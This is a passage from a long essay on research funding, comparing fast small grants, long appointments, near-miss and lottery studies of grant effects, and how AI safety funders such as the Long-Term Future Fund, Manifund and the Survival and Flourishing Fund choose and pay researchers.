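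The emergency also made experts easy to find. Many virologists were already studying the new virus, and biologists from other fields were turning to it while lockdowns interrupted their normal work. Universities had done most of the selection years earlier by hiring each applicant to lead a group, so the founders didn't need to guess whether an unknown person could do research.

Universities also paid for salaries and laboratories, which is why a 10% limit on overheads could work. Someone without an employer would have to spend part of the grant on rent and wages, and would still have no laboratory.

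The universities also checked for harm. The founders complained that ethics boards and safety departments were too slow, and in many cases these offices probably were. But a reviewer could approve a project on a dangerous virus in minutes partly because the work could not begin until these offices had looked at the risks. A funder that pays people outside institutions has to check for harm itself or go without those checks.

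The advantage of speed faded quickly even during the pandemic, as the move to 14 days in July showed. The founders also ran short of money and paused applications, and by January 2022 they had given away everything they had raised. Other parts of the method, including the short form, the champion rule and the one-paragraph reports, don't depend on a crisis.

Cowen told Inside Philanthropy that speed depended mostly on commitment from an organization's leaders, and that foundations and government funders were asking him how to achieve it. Mills doubted that they could, because he thought the model needed leaders who wanted to disrupt the system. He also thought Canada's health research agency could not simply adopt it.

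### Copies in biology and ageing research

The closest copy is Impetus Grants, which Martin Borch Jensen and Lada Nuzhna started in 2021 for research on ageing. It offers $10,000 to $500,000, the same range as Fast Grants, and decides within three weeks. Its reviewers ask whether a project could work rather than whether it could fail, and one strong supporter is usually enough. According to New Science, a research charity that Cowen advised and helped to fund, Impetus also arranged a special issue of the journal *GeroScience* for its grantees' results, including negative ones. Fast Grants had no equivalent, although its recipients had to post their papers publicly.

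Impetus accepted 15% of applicants in its first round and, unlike Fast Grants, considered people who did not run a laboratory. The rate was 26% for students and doctoral researchers, 16% for postdoctoral researchers and 9.6% for people outside academia. The published rates don't show why people outside academia were accepted less often. They may have had weaker proposals, or the reviewers may have doubted that they could do biology without a university's equipment.

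Impetus set out to fund research that nobody else was likely to support. Yet Asparouhova reports that Impetus estimated only about 27% of its first-round projects could not have found traditional funding, far below the 64% in the Fast Grants survey. The two figures are not comparable, because one is the funder's estimate and the other is the recipients' own answer, and they concern different fields. But the gap is a reason not to take recipients' answers at face value.

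Asparouhova also traces Repro Grants, for female reproductive biology, and a climate research programme at the Experiment Foundation to Fast Grants. She is sympathetic to the movement and has ties to it, since Schmidt Futures, a Fast Grants donor, paid for her study and Emergent Ventures gave her a grant. Her interviewees still commonly complained that grants of this kind are usually too small to support a project for long, so recipients began looking for their next funder almost as soon as the money arrived. Fast Grants recipients such as Maguire and Bell could move on to government grants, which are much easier to get with a university post.

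The Experiment Foundation, whose grants average about $5,000, later tried regranting, in which it gives scientists budgets of $50,000 to $100,000 to fund other people's projects. *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* (Lang, 2024), by the foundation's director, reviews three years and 250 grants and considers how the NSF might make small, quick grants of its own. The Fast Grants name has spread more widely than the method, and OpenAI later used the name for its Superalignment Fast Grants.

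Collison and Hsu drew a different lesson from Fast Grants. In December 2021 they helped to found the Arc Institute, a biomedical research centre in Palo Alto, with pledges of more than $650 million, about 13 times what Fast Grants had raised. Arc pays scientists for renewable eight-year terms and does not tie the money to a project, as most recipients in the 2021 survey had said they wanted. It is more like Woodward's research associateships of a century earlier than a fast grant, because it gives long-term support to people whose ability others have already recognised.

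## Studies with comparison groups, 2011–2026

The Arc Institute's long renewable terms resemble those of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical research. HHMI appoints scientists for several years at a time while they stay at their universities, lets them change direction freely, and tolerates a disappointing first term. An ordinary NIH grant funds a specified project, and the NIH is much less forgiving at renewal. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, used this contrast to test whether scientists do more original work when a funder backs them for a long time and forgives early failure.

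### Long appointments and a famous medal

HHMI picks scientists who are already doing exceptionally well, so a comparison with average NIH grantees would mostly measure selection. The economists instead compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won other prestigious awards early in their careers. They gave more weight to comparison scientists whose records made them plausible HHMI choices, a method called propensity-score weighting. They also compared changes in output instead of levels. If the investigators went from four papers a year to six while the comparison group went from four to five, the estimated effect of HHMI would be one extra paper a year, not two.

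By this measure, HHMI's support led its investigators to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published more flops, papers that drew fewer citations than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both highly cited papers and flops suggests that they were taking more risks, because scientists who were simply better than the comparison group should have had fewer flops.

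Weighting can balance only what appears in the records. HHMI's reviewers also considered what candidates planned to do next, and if they could recognise scientists who were about to make a discovery, part of the 96% is due to selection. HHMI's investigators also received generous budgets and considerable prestige, so the study cannot show that the long terms alone caused the rest. Prestige probably contributed less than the budgets, since Azoulay's other study of HHMI found that the new status had little effect by itself.

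The study appeared two years before the MacArthur Foundation wrote that it could find no suitable comparison group. The economists had formed one from winners of other prizes. Their result is good evidence for patient funding of people who already have a laboratory and a track record, but it provides little evidence about people who have neither.

*Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compared winners of the Fields Medal with "similarly brilliant contenders" who did not win. The medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, goes every four years to at most four people under 40 and brings a small sum of money and little else besides recognition. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the medallists published less and moved into topics that were new to them.

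The similar rates beforehand suggest that the groups were well matched. The age limit also helps the comparison, since some contenders miss out partly because they turn 40 in the wrong year. Some of the later decline may still be reversion to the mean, as with the MacArthur fellows' citations.

The decline need not be a loss, because a change of subject slows mathematicians down for a while, as it does Nobel laureates.

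Like the Fields medallists, HHMI's investigators explored new subjects, but their output rose. One possible reason is that HHMI reviews its investigators again after a few years, whereas a Fields Medal is permanent. Another is that HHMI also paid for assistants and equipment. Both explanations are guesses, because the studies cover such different fields. Medallists usually have permanent university posts, so they can publish less for a few years without losing their income, but someone who lives from grant to grant could not.

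### Just above and just below the line

Applicants who narrowly miss a grant make a closer comparison group, and they are easiest to identify when a funder ranks its applicants and funds them strictly in order. The Veni, a Dutch grant of up to €250,000 for researchers who have recently finished a doctorate, is awarded this way. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares applicants one or two places above the Veni cutoff with those one or two places below it, and follows them for at least eight years.

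*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Dutch analysis on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Britain. Most programmes had no strict cutoff, so the researchers estimated one and used the five successful and five unsuccessful applications closest to it in each round. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 408 winners of grants from Britain's Medical Research Council with 406 unsuccessful finalists, using weighting as the HHMI study had.

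| | Bol and colleagues | Traag and colleagues | Stavropoulou and Viney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Recent doctorates, all subjects | Early-career researchers, six funders | Medical researchers seeking their first grant as leader |
| Later funding, winners against losers | 26% against 10% won a mid-career grant | 20% against 18% won a later grant | Winners had significantly more research income |
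| Papers and citations | No jump at the line | No clear difference after the first decision | No overall difference; women who won gained citations |

The Dutch winners received about €180,000 more in research funding than the near misses over eight years, not counting the Veni itself. By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the near misses. The grant helped the winners' careers but did not raise their publications or citations, which showed no jump at the funding cutoff.

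Part of the gap arose because discouraged near misses were less likely to apply for the mid-career grant. Only 40% of them applied, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Among applicants, about 25% of the near misses and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. By this estimate, discouragement accounts for roughly a third of the gap. The rest could come from reviewers who were impressed by the first award, or from the time it gave winners to prepare a stronger proposal.

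Dutch applicants do not learn their rank, so a researcher who missed funding by one place may think the committee dismissed the idea. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost almost nothing.

The Dutch effect is probably unusually large. Near the funding line, Traag and colleagues found a gap of two or three percentage points, which could be due to chance because the comparison included only 1,699 applications. The Veni is part of the main scheme for young Dutch scientists, so losing it may matter more than losing a similar grant elsewhere. Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’*, a summary by the organisation behind the larger study, reports the effect across all the funders, but the study itself found it less evident at Canada's health research agency. According to both, past winners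 got more money mainly because they applied more often. In the researchers' model, 36% of funded applicants had applied again within five years, compared with 29% of unfunded applicants with the same estimated quality.

The larger study also shows how a near-miss comparison can mislead if it counts only people who apply again. In 2019 Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang reported that young American scientists who narrowly lost an NIH grant, and later applied again, produced more highly cited work than narrow winners, which suggested that failure makes people stronger. But suppose that 100 winners and 100 near misses each include 50 strong scientists and 50 average ones. If 30 winners of each kind apply again, but only 30 strong near misses do, the returning near misses will all be strong and will look better than the winners, although nobody has improved. Traag and colleagues found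 the same pattern in the same years and thought this was the most likely explanation, because the pattern disappeared when they counted everyone who had first applied. A reviewer of their paper said that a single funder seemed to be responsible for the pattern. Any fund that follows up only the people who stayed in its field faces the same problem.

Stavropoulou and Viney dropped 45 of the 451 people who lost at the final stage because they had won an early-career award from another funder. These 45 were presumably among the best of the losers, so leaving them out biases the comparison in the opposite direction, in the grant's favor. That makes the extra income look larger than it should, but it makes the lack of any overall gain in papers or citations more convincing.

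Their finding about women is less secure. Women who won were later cited more than women who lost, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and men showed no such difference. But the researchers tested six measures of publication for each sex, and the strongest result (p = 0.007) would not pass a strict correction for 12 tests. Their interviews suggest why the effect might be real. Of 24 women, 14 had taken maternity leave during the award, and women stressed the value of its protected time. One of the two researchers, Viney, works for the public body that includes the Medical Research Council, so he was assessing his own employer's grants.

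The lack of a gain in output is consistent with earlier work. Jacob and Lefgren, whose study of NIH applicants Stavropoulou and Viney cite, found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over five years. Rejected scientists often find money elsewhere, and many still have a university salary. The Medical Research Council requires a letter from an institution willing to host the applicant. A rejected applicant without an employer may have to take an unrelated job, so a grant might make a larger difference to whether that person does research at all. These studies give no direct evidence of this, but any fund that keeps its ranked list of applicants could use the same method.

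### Can reviewers pick winners?

Near-miss comparisons assume that reviewers cannot tell apart the applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. If reviewers cannot tell applicants apart anywhere in the ranking, careful selection is a waste of time.

*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The relationship held after Li and Agha controlled for each scientist's publications, earlier grants, career stage and university, so reviewers were not just rewarding famous names. Lars Lefgren, the economist whose own study had found so little extra output, told Science News that reviewers "do on average have a clue" (*A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed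 research*).

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They recreated the NIH's process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications and found that the reviewers did not agree on which applications were good. An application's score depended more on the reviewer than on its content.

The team's slides for the NIH, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), report agreement on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After panels discussed an application, agreement was 0.67 among members of the same panel but -0.05 between different panels. A fund should therefore not take its committee's agreement after discussion as a sign that the committee is right.

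The two results are compatible because one measures agreement between reviewers and the other measures how well scores predict later success. One reviewer's score can be mostly noise and still contain a little information, which researchers can detect by averaging over 130,000 grants. If agreement between single reviewers is 0.08, a standard formula gives the average of three reviewers' scores a reliability of about 0.2. Scores that unreliable could still correlate with later success at up to about 0.45. When other researchers reanalysed Li and Agha's data for grants in the best-scoring fifth, the correlation between score and later productivity was only about 0.09.

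A correlation of 0.09 means that if two of those grants are picked at random, the one with the better score will turn out better about 53% of the time. That advantage over chance adds up across thousands of grants, but a fund that makes 50 grants a year could not tell it from luck.

The agreement between panels, -0.05, is harder to reconcile with any predictive skill. Taken literally, it means that one panel's verdict gives no information about another's. But the estimate comes from only 25 applications and a few panels, which is too small a sample to distinguish no agreement from slight agreement.

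Both studies also looked only at strong applications. All 25 in the experiment had eventually won funding, and Li and Agha had no results for the proposals the NIH turned down. Reviewers agree least when everything they read is good. This may be why Alexander's biology judges agreed so much better, since their applications ranged from professors' projects to plans that could never work. But range doesn't fully explain the difference, because agreement was also low in another experiment, in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had rejected.

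Reviewers can probably screen out hopeless applications, and they have a slight ability to rank good ones. It is unclear whether this is also true for applications from unaffiliated newcomers. The NIH's reviewers had a detailed plan and often years of published work to judge from, while a funder of newcomers may have only two pages and a conversation. But newcomers vary more than established professors do, which should make the best and worst of them easier to recognise.

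### Ireland's lottery for artists

If reviewers can barely rank good applicants, a funder loses little by choosing among them at random. The applicants who aren't chosen can then serve as a control group, because they differ from the winners only by chance. Tracking them shows how often similar people succeed without the money, a figure that both sides of the argument over the Thiel Fellowship lack.

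Ireland ran the largest trial of this kind for people who work for themselves. From 2022, its Basic Income for the Arts pilot paid 2,000 artists and creative workers €325 a week, regardless of what they produced. The minister told parliament that the pilot was a randomised controlled trial and that the department would survey recipients and the control group every six months (Oireachtas, 2023). The control group came from eligible applicants who were not selected in the random draw (Government of Ireland, *Early research findings of Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme*).

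People who lose a lottery have little reason to keep filling in questionnaires for the organiser, so Ireland paid each member of the control group €650 a year for two surveys (UBI Lab Network, *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot*). Each recipient got far more, €16,900 a year. ACX Grants, which did not pay people to report, got no update from almost a quarter of its grantees.

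After two years, recipients were spending 11 more hours a week on their creative work than the control group, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts*. The payment came to about €30 for each extra hour. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that recipients worked over three hours a week less outside the arts. The remaining extra hours must have come from elsewhere, such as rest, family or unpaid jobs in the arts. RTÉ also reported that recipients were less anxious and depressed, and less likely to go without basic necessities.

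Recipients were chosen at random, so the results can't be explained by the state having picked harder workers. The answers could still be biased, because everyone knew which group they were in and recipients who wanted the scheme to continue had a reason to report long hours. Some members of the control group may also have cut back on their art out of disappointment. The trial measured hours, spending and wellbeing, which are conditions for good work but do not show whether the paintings or plays were any better.

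The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* reports that the official cost-benefit analysis found a return of €1.39 for every euro of net cost, which was just under €72 million after taxes and savings on welfare payments. Almost €80 million of the benefit is the money value that consultants put on better psychological wellbeing, and €16.9 million is the value of audiences' engagement with the arts (Department of Culture, Communications and Sport, 2025). Without the wellbeing benefit, the return falls to about 28 cents per euro. Ireland may reasonably want happier artists, but a research funder would be paying for research and could not count most of that benefit.

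Recipients of Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts were chosen by lottery, but they still reported "a sense of legitimacy and validation" in interviews with the sociologist Jenny Dagg. The Government of Ireland's *Recipients of Basic Income for the Arts share their experiences* summarises these interviews. Part of the certification effect may therefore come from how grantees see themselves and need no expert verdict. The effect on other people should be weaker, because a gallery owner learns nothing about an artist's talent from the result of a draw.

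The Irish artists are the people in these studies most like unaffiliated individuals, since many are self-employed and the money went to them directly. The trial is good evidence that a modest, dependable income lets such people do more of their chosen work. Researchers, unlike artists, need colleagues who will notice their mistakes, so more hours alone may help them less. The trial measured the average effect on eligible applicants. A funder that chose well could do better than that average, but would need its own comparison to show it.

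### Partly random research grants

The British Academy, Britain's national body for the humanities and social sciences, awards its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 by random draw among the applications that experts judge good enough. It started doing this in 2022 because it had far more applicants than grants. The Academy says it hoped to save its assessors' time and leave less room for unconscious bias. In 2024 it extended the method to a scheme for early-career researchers.

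The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported winners from a wider range of ethnic groups and institutions. After four rounds of the lottery, Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) found that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying as well as winning, and that rejected applicants accepted the result more readily. Because the mix of applicants also changed, the Academy cannot attribute all of the change in winners to removing bias from the final choice. Some people may have applied only because they heard it was a lottery, and a draw from a different pool would give different winners even if the old panels had been fair.

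These figures show who got the money. To find out what the grants achieved, the Academy could follow the applicants who passed the quality check but lost the draw. It has asked two outside academics, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, to analyse the trial. The grants are small and scholars in these subjects may take years to publish a book, so any effect could take a long time to appear.

The British Academy lets anyone with a doctorate who lives in the UK apply for its Small Research Grants as an "independent scholar", without a university (*Small Research Grants FAQs 2025 2026*, 2025). The grant covers research expenses, as the Royal Society's grants did at first, but not the recipient's own time, so an independent scholar needs another income. A follow-up would therefore show what a few thousand pounds of expenses does for independent scholars who can already support themselves, but not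 what a salary would do.

*Grants go random to beat bias*, published by the grant-management software company SmartyGrants, lists schemes in New Zealand, Germany and Austria that draw lots to fund exploratory research. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties. Even a tie-break creates a small control group if the funder records who lost the draw and checks on them later.

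## AI safety funders and the small fast grant, 2017–2026

The British Academy's small grants suit independent scholars who already have an income. Independent AI safety researchers often have none, and since 2017 several funders have paid their living costs as well as their research expenses. Only some of these funders name an earlier scheme as a model, but they all had to decide how to find people, how quickly to respond and what to ask in return.

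### Part-time managers at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, when few other funders paid for AI safety work. It made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million before it closed. Its managers had jobs in the field and chose grants part-time. Caleb Parikh, the fund's last head, wrote in EA Funds' closing announcement that this was deliberate. He thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work, and so rarely understand a subject well enough to back a good idea that others have overlooked.

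*Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, a 2022 essay by one of the fund's guest managers, explains why the managers spent little time on each application. More time would not have changed the decision on the best or worst applications, and most borderline ones would do a modest amount of good at best. The managers usually rejected serious applications because they doubted that the applicant could do that particular project. But they rarely explained a rejection in detail, and outsiders often concluded that the fund disliked the topic. Similarly, nobody told Dutch researchers who narrowly missed a Veni grant how close they had come.

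Most of the fund's 34 grantees in late 2021 were individuals. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists $50,000 for John Wentworth to spend six months on general AI safety research and $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to work as his apprentice for nine months. Anson Ho, a recent physics graduate, received $4,800 to study how suddenly AI might advance. The largest grant it describes to an individual, $250,000, paid for Kristaps Zilgalvis to take a biology degree in California. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, worried that offers to pay for degrees would attract applicants who only pretended to be interested in the cause.

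The managers often relied on others' judgement, as patrons once did. Oliver Habryka knew little about Eziz but thought highly of Wentworth, whom the fund had supported before. He did not look closely at a $70,000 grant to the policy researcher David Manheim, because another institute would have been happy to pay for Manheim's time.

Bergal and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 54%, but this leaves out applications the managers rejected at first sight. The guest manager suspected these were more than half of all applications. If they were exactly half, the fund accepted 27% of all applications. The essay also warns against comparing funders' acceptance rates, because some attract far weaker applicants than others.

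By early 2023 the fund was receiving about 90 applications a month, up from 35 in late 2021, and some applicants waited a long time. One complained of having heard nothing since April despite sending two emails over four months, and a manager apologised. The median response time was 29 days, but that doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. An applicant without a salary can plan for a two-month wait, but not for one of unknown length.

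The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that now houses EA Funds, had already learned how much work small grants take when it ran EA Grants in 2017, with three staff members and a budget of £500,000. The staff received 722 applications, rejected 413 after an initial review and interviewed 63 people, most of them in three ten-minute conversations. They funded 22 candidates and referred 11 more to the funder now called Coefficient Giving.

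EA Grants took about 740 hours of staff time, or 34 hours per grant, while reviewers for Fast Grants spent between one and a half and three hours per award. Much of the Centre's time went into building a reusable system, but its staff also had to assess people no university had vouched for. The Centre estimated that it distributed about £600 per hour worked, compared with about £20,000 at the larger funder. Cowen blames this fixed-cost problem for foundations' reluctance to make small grants.

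### Regranting before and after FTX

The FTX Future Fund, which began spending in 2022, combined an open call for applications with regranting. The guest manager's essay sums up the fund's style as "be bold, be daring". Regranting let the fund use the knowledge of people it could never have hired. They could support odd ideas without a committee's approval, but all the fund's money depended on one company.

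When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that they would probably be unable to honour many of the grants they had promised. FTX later sued Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs the discussion site LessWrong. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for funding, and by its own ratings 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would not have met it. In 2023 it also put on hold the weakest 40% of the grants it still wanted to make. Someone who has left a job for a promised grant may lose their whole income if the grant falls through.

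Manifund, the charity that handles payments for ACX Grants, has since started regranting. It traces its emphasis on speed to Fast Grants, the Future Fund and its staff's own experience as grantees. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totaling $5.1 million and averaging about $15,000. Between April 2025 and June 2026 the grants ranged from $50 to $200,000. One regrantor, Joel Becker, gave $32,000 for someone's three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering, and another, Ryan Kidd, gave $600 towards presenting a poster in Tokyo.

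The regrantors spent $2.0 million in those 15 months, more than half of it on eight projects, most of which were organisations or established teams. Seven of the eight received money from more than one regrantor. The AI researcher Neel Nanda gave $200,000 to the research group Forethought after asking it to apply, and four other regrantors added $165,000. Regrantors have good reasons to share large costs, but the overlap means that the 22 regrantors provide fewer than 22 independent judgements. They publish the reasons for their grants, which gives outsiders more to check than Cowen's lists of winners.

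Austin Chen of Manifund is worried about another collapse. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), he asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years, because he suspects that the field's largest donors hold much of their wealth in AI. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Another comment suggested that money might matter less if AI progress stalled, but a researcher halfway through a grant would still need it. Carnegie's bonds, by comparison, were meant to give his institution the same income every year.

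### Lightspeed Grants and Superalignment Fast Grants

Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightspeed Grants in 2023. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* described a minimal application for requests of $5,000 to $5 million and a budget of $5 million. The round distributed about $10 million. Lightcone invited a group of trusted people to make some grants immediately on their own authority, and told every applicant within two weeks whether they would receive one. The full round was due to take up to 60 days.

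Lightcone did not repeat the scheme. It had paid five evaluators $20,000 each and spent about eight months of staff time on the round. Habryka, who runs the charity, thought further rounds would need about $500,000 a year for running costs, and he had trouble raising money for them. Fast Grants had avoided this problem by using the Mercatus Center's existing payment system.

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants were for research on keeping very capable AI systems under control. The name was borrowed from the original Fast Grants, and it led people to expect a simple application. A blogger wanted the application to make people think harder about neglected questions, and a reader replied that this would turn a fast grants programme into "an NIH process". The reader was right that long forms waste good applicants' time, but a short form works best when reviewers can learn about the applicant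 another way, as the original Fast Grants reviewers could from a university post.

### How the S-process divides the money

Lightspeed Grants borrowed its method for allocating money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his grants. In this method, called the S-process (short for "simulation process"), each evaluator estimates how valuable each additional sum would be to each project. The first $50,000 might pay a researcher's salary and be very valuable, while the next $50,000 might pay for a less useful assistant. The donor makes the same kind of estimate about the evaluators to decide how much money to allocate on each one's advice.

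Software then calculates the grants. In the version that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes, the algorithm goes through the evaluators in turn and assigns the next portion of money to the project that evaluator values most. In the newer version that Lightcone uses, evaluators who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to the money they direct.

Suppose a donor has $300,000 and two evaluators, Ana and Ben. Both rank an interpretability study first and think it needs $90,000. After that, Ana would fund a policy newsletter and Ben a mathematician's salary, each up to $150,000. If the donor lets Ana direct $200,000 and Ben $100,000, Ana pays $60,000 towards the study and Ben $30,000. That leaves Ana $140,000 for the newsletter and Ben $70,000 for the mathematician. The table compares this with an equal split.

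| Project | Ana directs $200,000, Ben $100,000 | Each directs $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study, which both want | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Policy newsletter, which only Ana wants | $140,000 | $105,000 |
| Mathematician's salary, which only Ben wants | $70,000 | $105,000 |

The donor can change how much to trust Ana without reading any applications, and immediately see how each project's funding would change. Neither evaluator has a veto, so the mathematician gets money even though Ana would give nothing. This works much like the Fast Grants rule of looking for a champion instead of a consensus. A regrantor can also fund something nobody else likes, but in the S-process the donor sees the proposed grants before paying for them.

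Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve evaluators recommended $34.33 million in grants for Tallinn to make. About a tenth of the money followed an artificial evaluator that averaged everyone's opinions, and the rest followed the separate groups' recommendations.

These groups, called tracks, disagreed sharply. The six evaluators on the main track recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme, while the three on the "freedom" track recommended $1,002,000. For SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, the main track recommended $1,423,000 and the freedom track $77,000. The gaps overstate the disagreement, because the tracks had different purposes and evaluators may have held back where they expected others to pay. Still, a single panel drawn from either track would have produced a very different list of recommendations.

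The fund lets selected people make "speculation grants" before a round ends, and $6.15 million of the total had already gone out this way. James Payor, an independent researcher, had received a $210,000 speculation grant, slightly more than the $202,000 that the full process later recommended.

### August 2026

EA Funds announced on 11 August 2026 that it was closing the Long-Term Future Fund and launching a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh wrote that other funders now made many of the same kinds of grant, and that he and his colleagues had found better uses for their time. Habryka, for instance, had just started a new funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

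Parikh also blamed legal difficulties. Most of the fund's grants caused no trouble, but many of those that excited him most went to individuals, companies or work close to politics. These took disproportionate time and exposed the Centre for Effective Altruism to more risk. He found that the charity's needs were changing which grants he would consider. He thought its caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

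The fund had struggled with such rules for years. A charity must be able to show that its money serves a charitable purpose, which is harder for a person's open-ended thinking than for a specific project. In 2021 the managers referred Wentworth's grant to a private donor because general research might stray outside the charity's scope. They did the same with a $60,000 grant for Peter Hartree, a former employee of a careers charity, because it can be hard to prove that "independent study" benefits the public.

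The Survival and Flourishing Fund usually pays a charity that agrees to receive the money for a researcher's work. In 2025 Wentworth's $258,000 was to go through Lightcone Infrastructure, and Payor's grant through a foundation. The fund's list for that round includes three researchers under their own names, whose grants total $690,000, or 2% of the round. An independent researcher may therefore still depend on an institution to handle the money, though it does not direct the work.

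The Transformative AI Fund still accepts individuals, and Parikh wrote in the closing announcement that he understood EA Funds to be working on the legal friction. But the new fund is mainly for organisations. In the launch announcement, EA Funds argues that fellowships, courses and upskilling grants already do a lot to find and develop people, while the field has too few organisations that can hire them. It also says that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens.

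Suppose 100 trained people compete for 60 jobs. Training ten more only adds applicants. A grant that starts an organisation with five staff raises the number of jobs to 65, if other donors later pay the salaries. The case for such grants is weaker if the shortage is of good founders, whom EA Funds admits it cannot create. Some past recipients of individual grants may be the founders it needs now.

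Woodward moved the Carnegie Institution's money from individuals to organisations for a related reason, within five years of its first grants. He built departments that the Institution owned, whereas EA Funds would give new groups their first money and leave them to find the rest elsewhere. Coefficient Giving made a similar move on a much larger scale in September 2026. Its Project Tailwind offers founders of AI safety initiatives up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

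Parikh and his colleagues kept control of about $2.8 million, roughly three-quarters of the old fund's remaining money, and planned to spend much of it through Lightcone Commons. The platform applies the S-process to several donors at once, including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what they are giving away. The platform normally keeps 3% of each grant and the evaluators 2%. It expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, so its share would be $450,000 to $750,000 before any discounts, to spend on running costs, whereas Lightspeed Grants had no comparable income.

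By mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided its first round and published a report on what it funded. In December the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators in 2025, skipped the usual yearly update to his guide to nonprofits. In *Giving Tuesday*, Zvi (2026) instead promised an account of his philanthropic work focused on the new platform.

### Compared with the older schemes

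| Funder | Who chooses | Time to an answer | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Grants, 2017 | Three staff members | Later than planned | £369,924 for 22 candidates |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2017–2026 | Part-time managers | Median of 29 days in 2022–23 | Just under $35 million in over 820 grants |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | Five evaluators, plus people who could pay at once | Two weeks for a first answer, up to 60 days planned for the round | About $10 million |
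| Manifund regranting | 22 regrantors | Not given | $5.1 million in 331 grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | Twelve evaluators, then Tallinn | Some money before the round ended | $34.33 million |
| Transformative AI Fund, from 2026 | Full-time staff | No target yet | About $0.9 million to start |
| Lightcone Commons, first round, 2026 | Evaluators whom donors choose to follow | Two months after the deadline | $15 million to $25 million expected |

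Most of these funders find people through open applications, as the Guggenheim Foundation and Emergent Ventures do, rather than through secret nominators, as MacArthur does. Regrantors also approach people directly. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested whether applicants shared its values, more explicitly than any of the older schemes did. It gave this great weight, even more than it gave to having a well-defined project, because it could not closely supervise the people it funded. This makes sense for a funder that wants a particular problem solved, but it favours people who already know the community's language. Such a funder may find few people outside its own circle, much as Carnegie's advisers found few outside the universities.

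The Long-Term Future Fund typically takes a month to decide, which is longer than Fast Grants took but less time than the MacArthur Foundation takes. The S-process is slow because evaluators must compare many projects. To compensate, funders have let selected people pay some applicants early. This arrangement draws more on Cowen's case for quick individual decisions than on the Fast Grants panel of reviewers.

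The terms of these grants most resemble those of the early Guggenheim fellowships, which covered a year's living costs for a proposed project. EA Grants made no award for longer than a year, and many Long-Term Future Fund grants covered three to nine months. MacArthur fellows get five years of funding and Thiel fellows get two. Wentworth received $50,000 for six months in 2021 and was still relying on grants in 2025. A researcher on a six-month grant has to start looking for the next one after about three months, and has little reason to begin a two-year project.

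Evidence about results is thin. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that about a quarter of its EA Grants projects would not have happened without the grants, and that the rest would have received less of the grantees' time. This was a self-assessment made before the projects had finished. It could have compared the 22 candidates it funded with the highest-ranked of the other 41 it interviewed, though some of those probably found money through another funder, to which it referred 11 candidates. Outsiders have mostly evaluated the funds rather than individual grants. Giving What We Can said in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that its assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund does not apply to the new fund, which has a different team. It plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027. Of the eight grantmakers it approached in 2026 about assessing their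 work on catastrophic risks, only one was ready. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact, and asks donors to judge it by those reports.

### Research without a price

AI safety research has no market price like the one investors put on a Thiel fellow's company. Even if the research prevents a disaster, nobody will be able to tell that it did.

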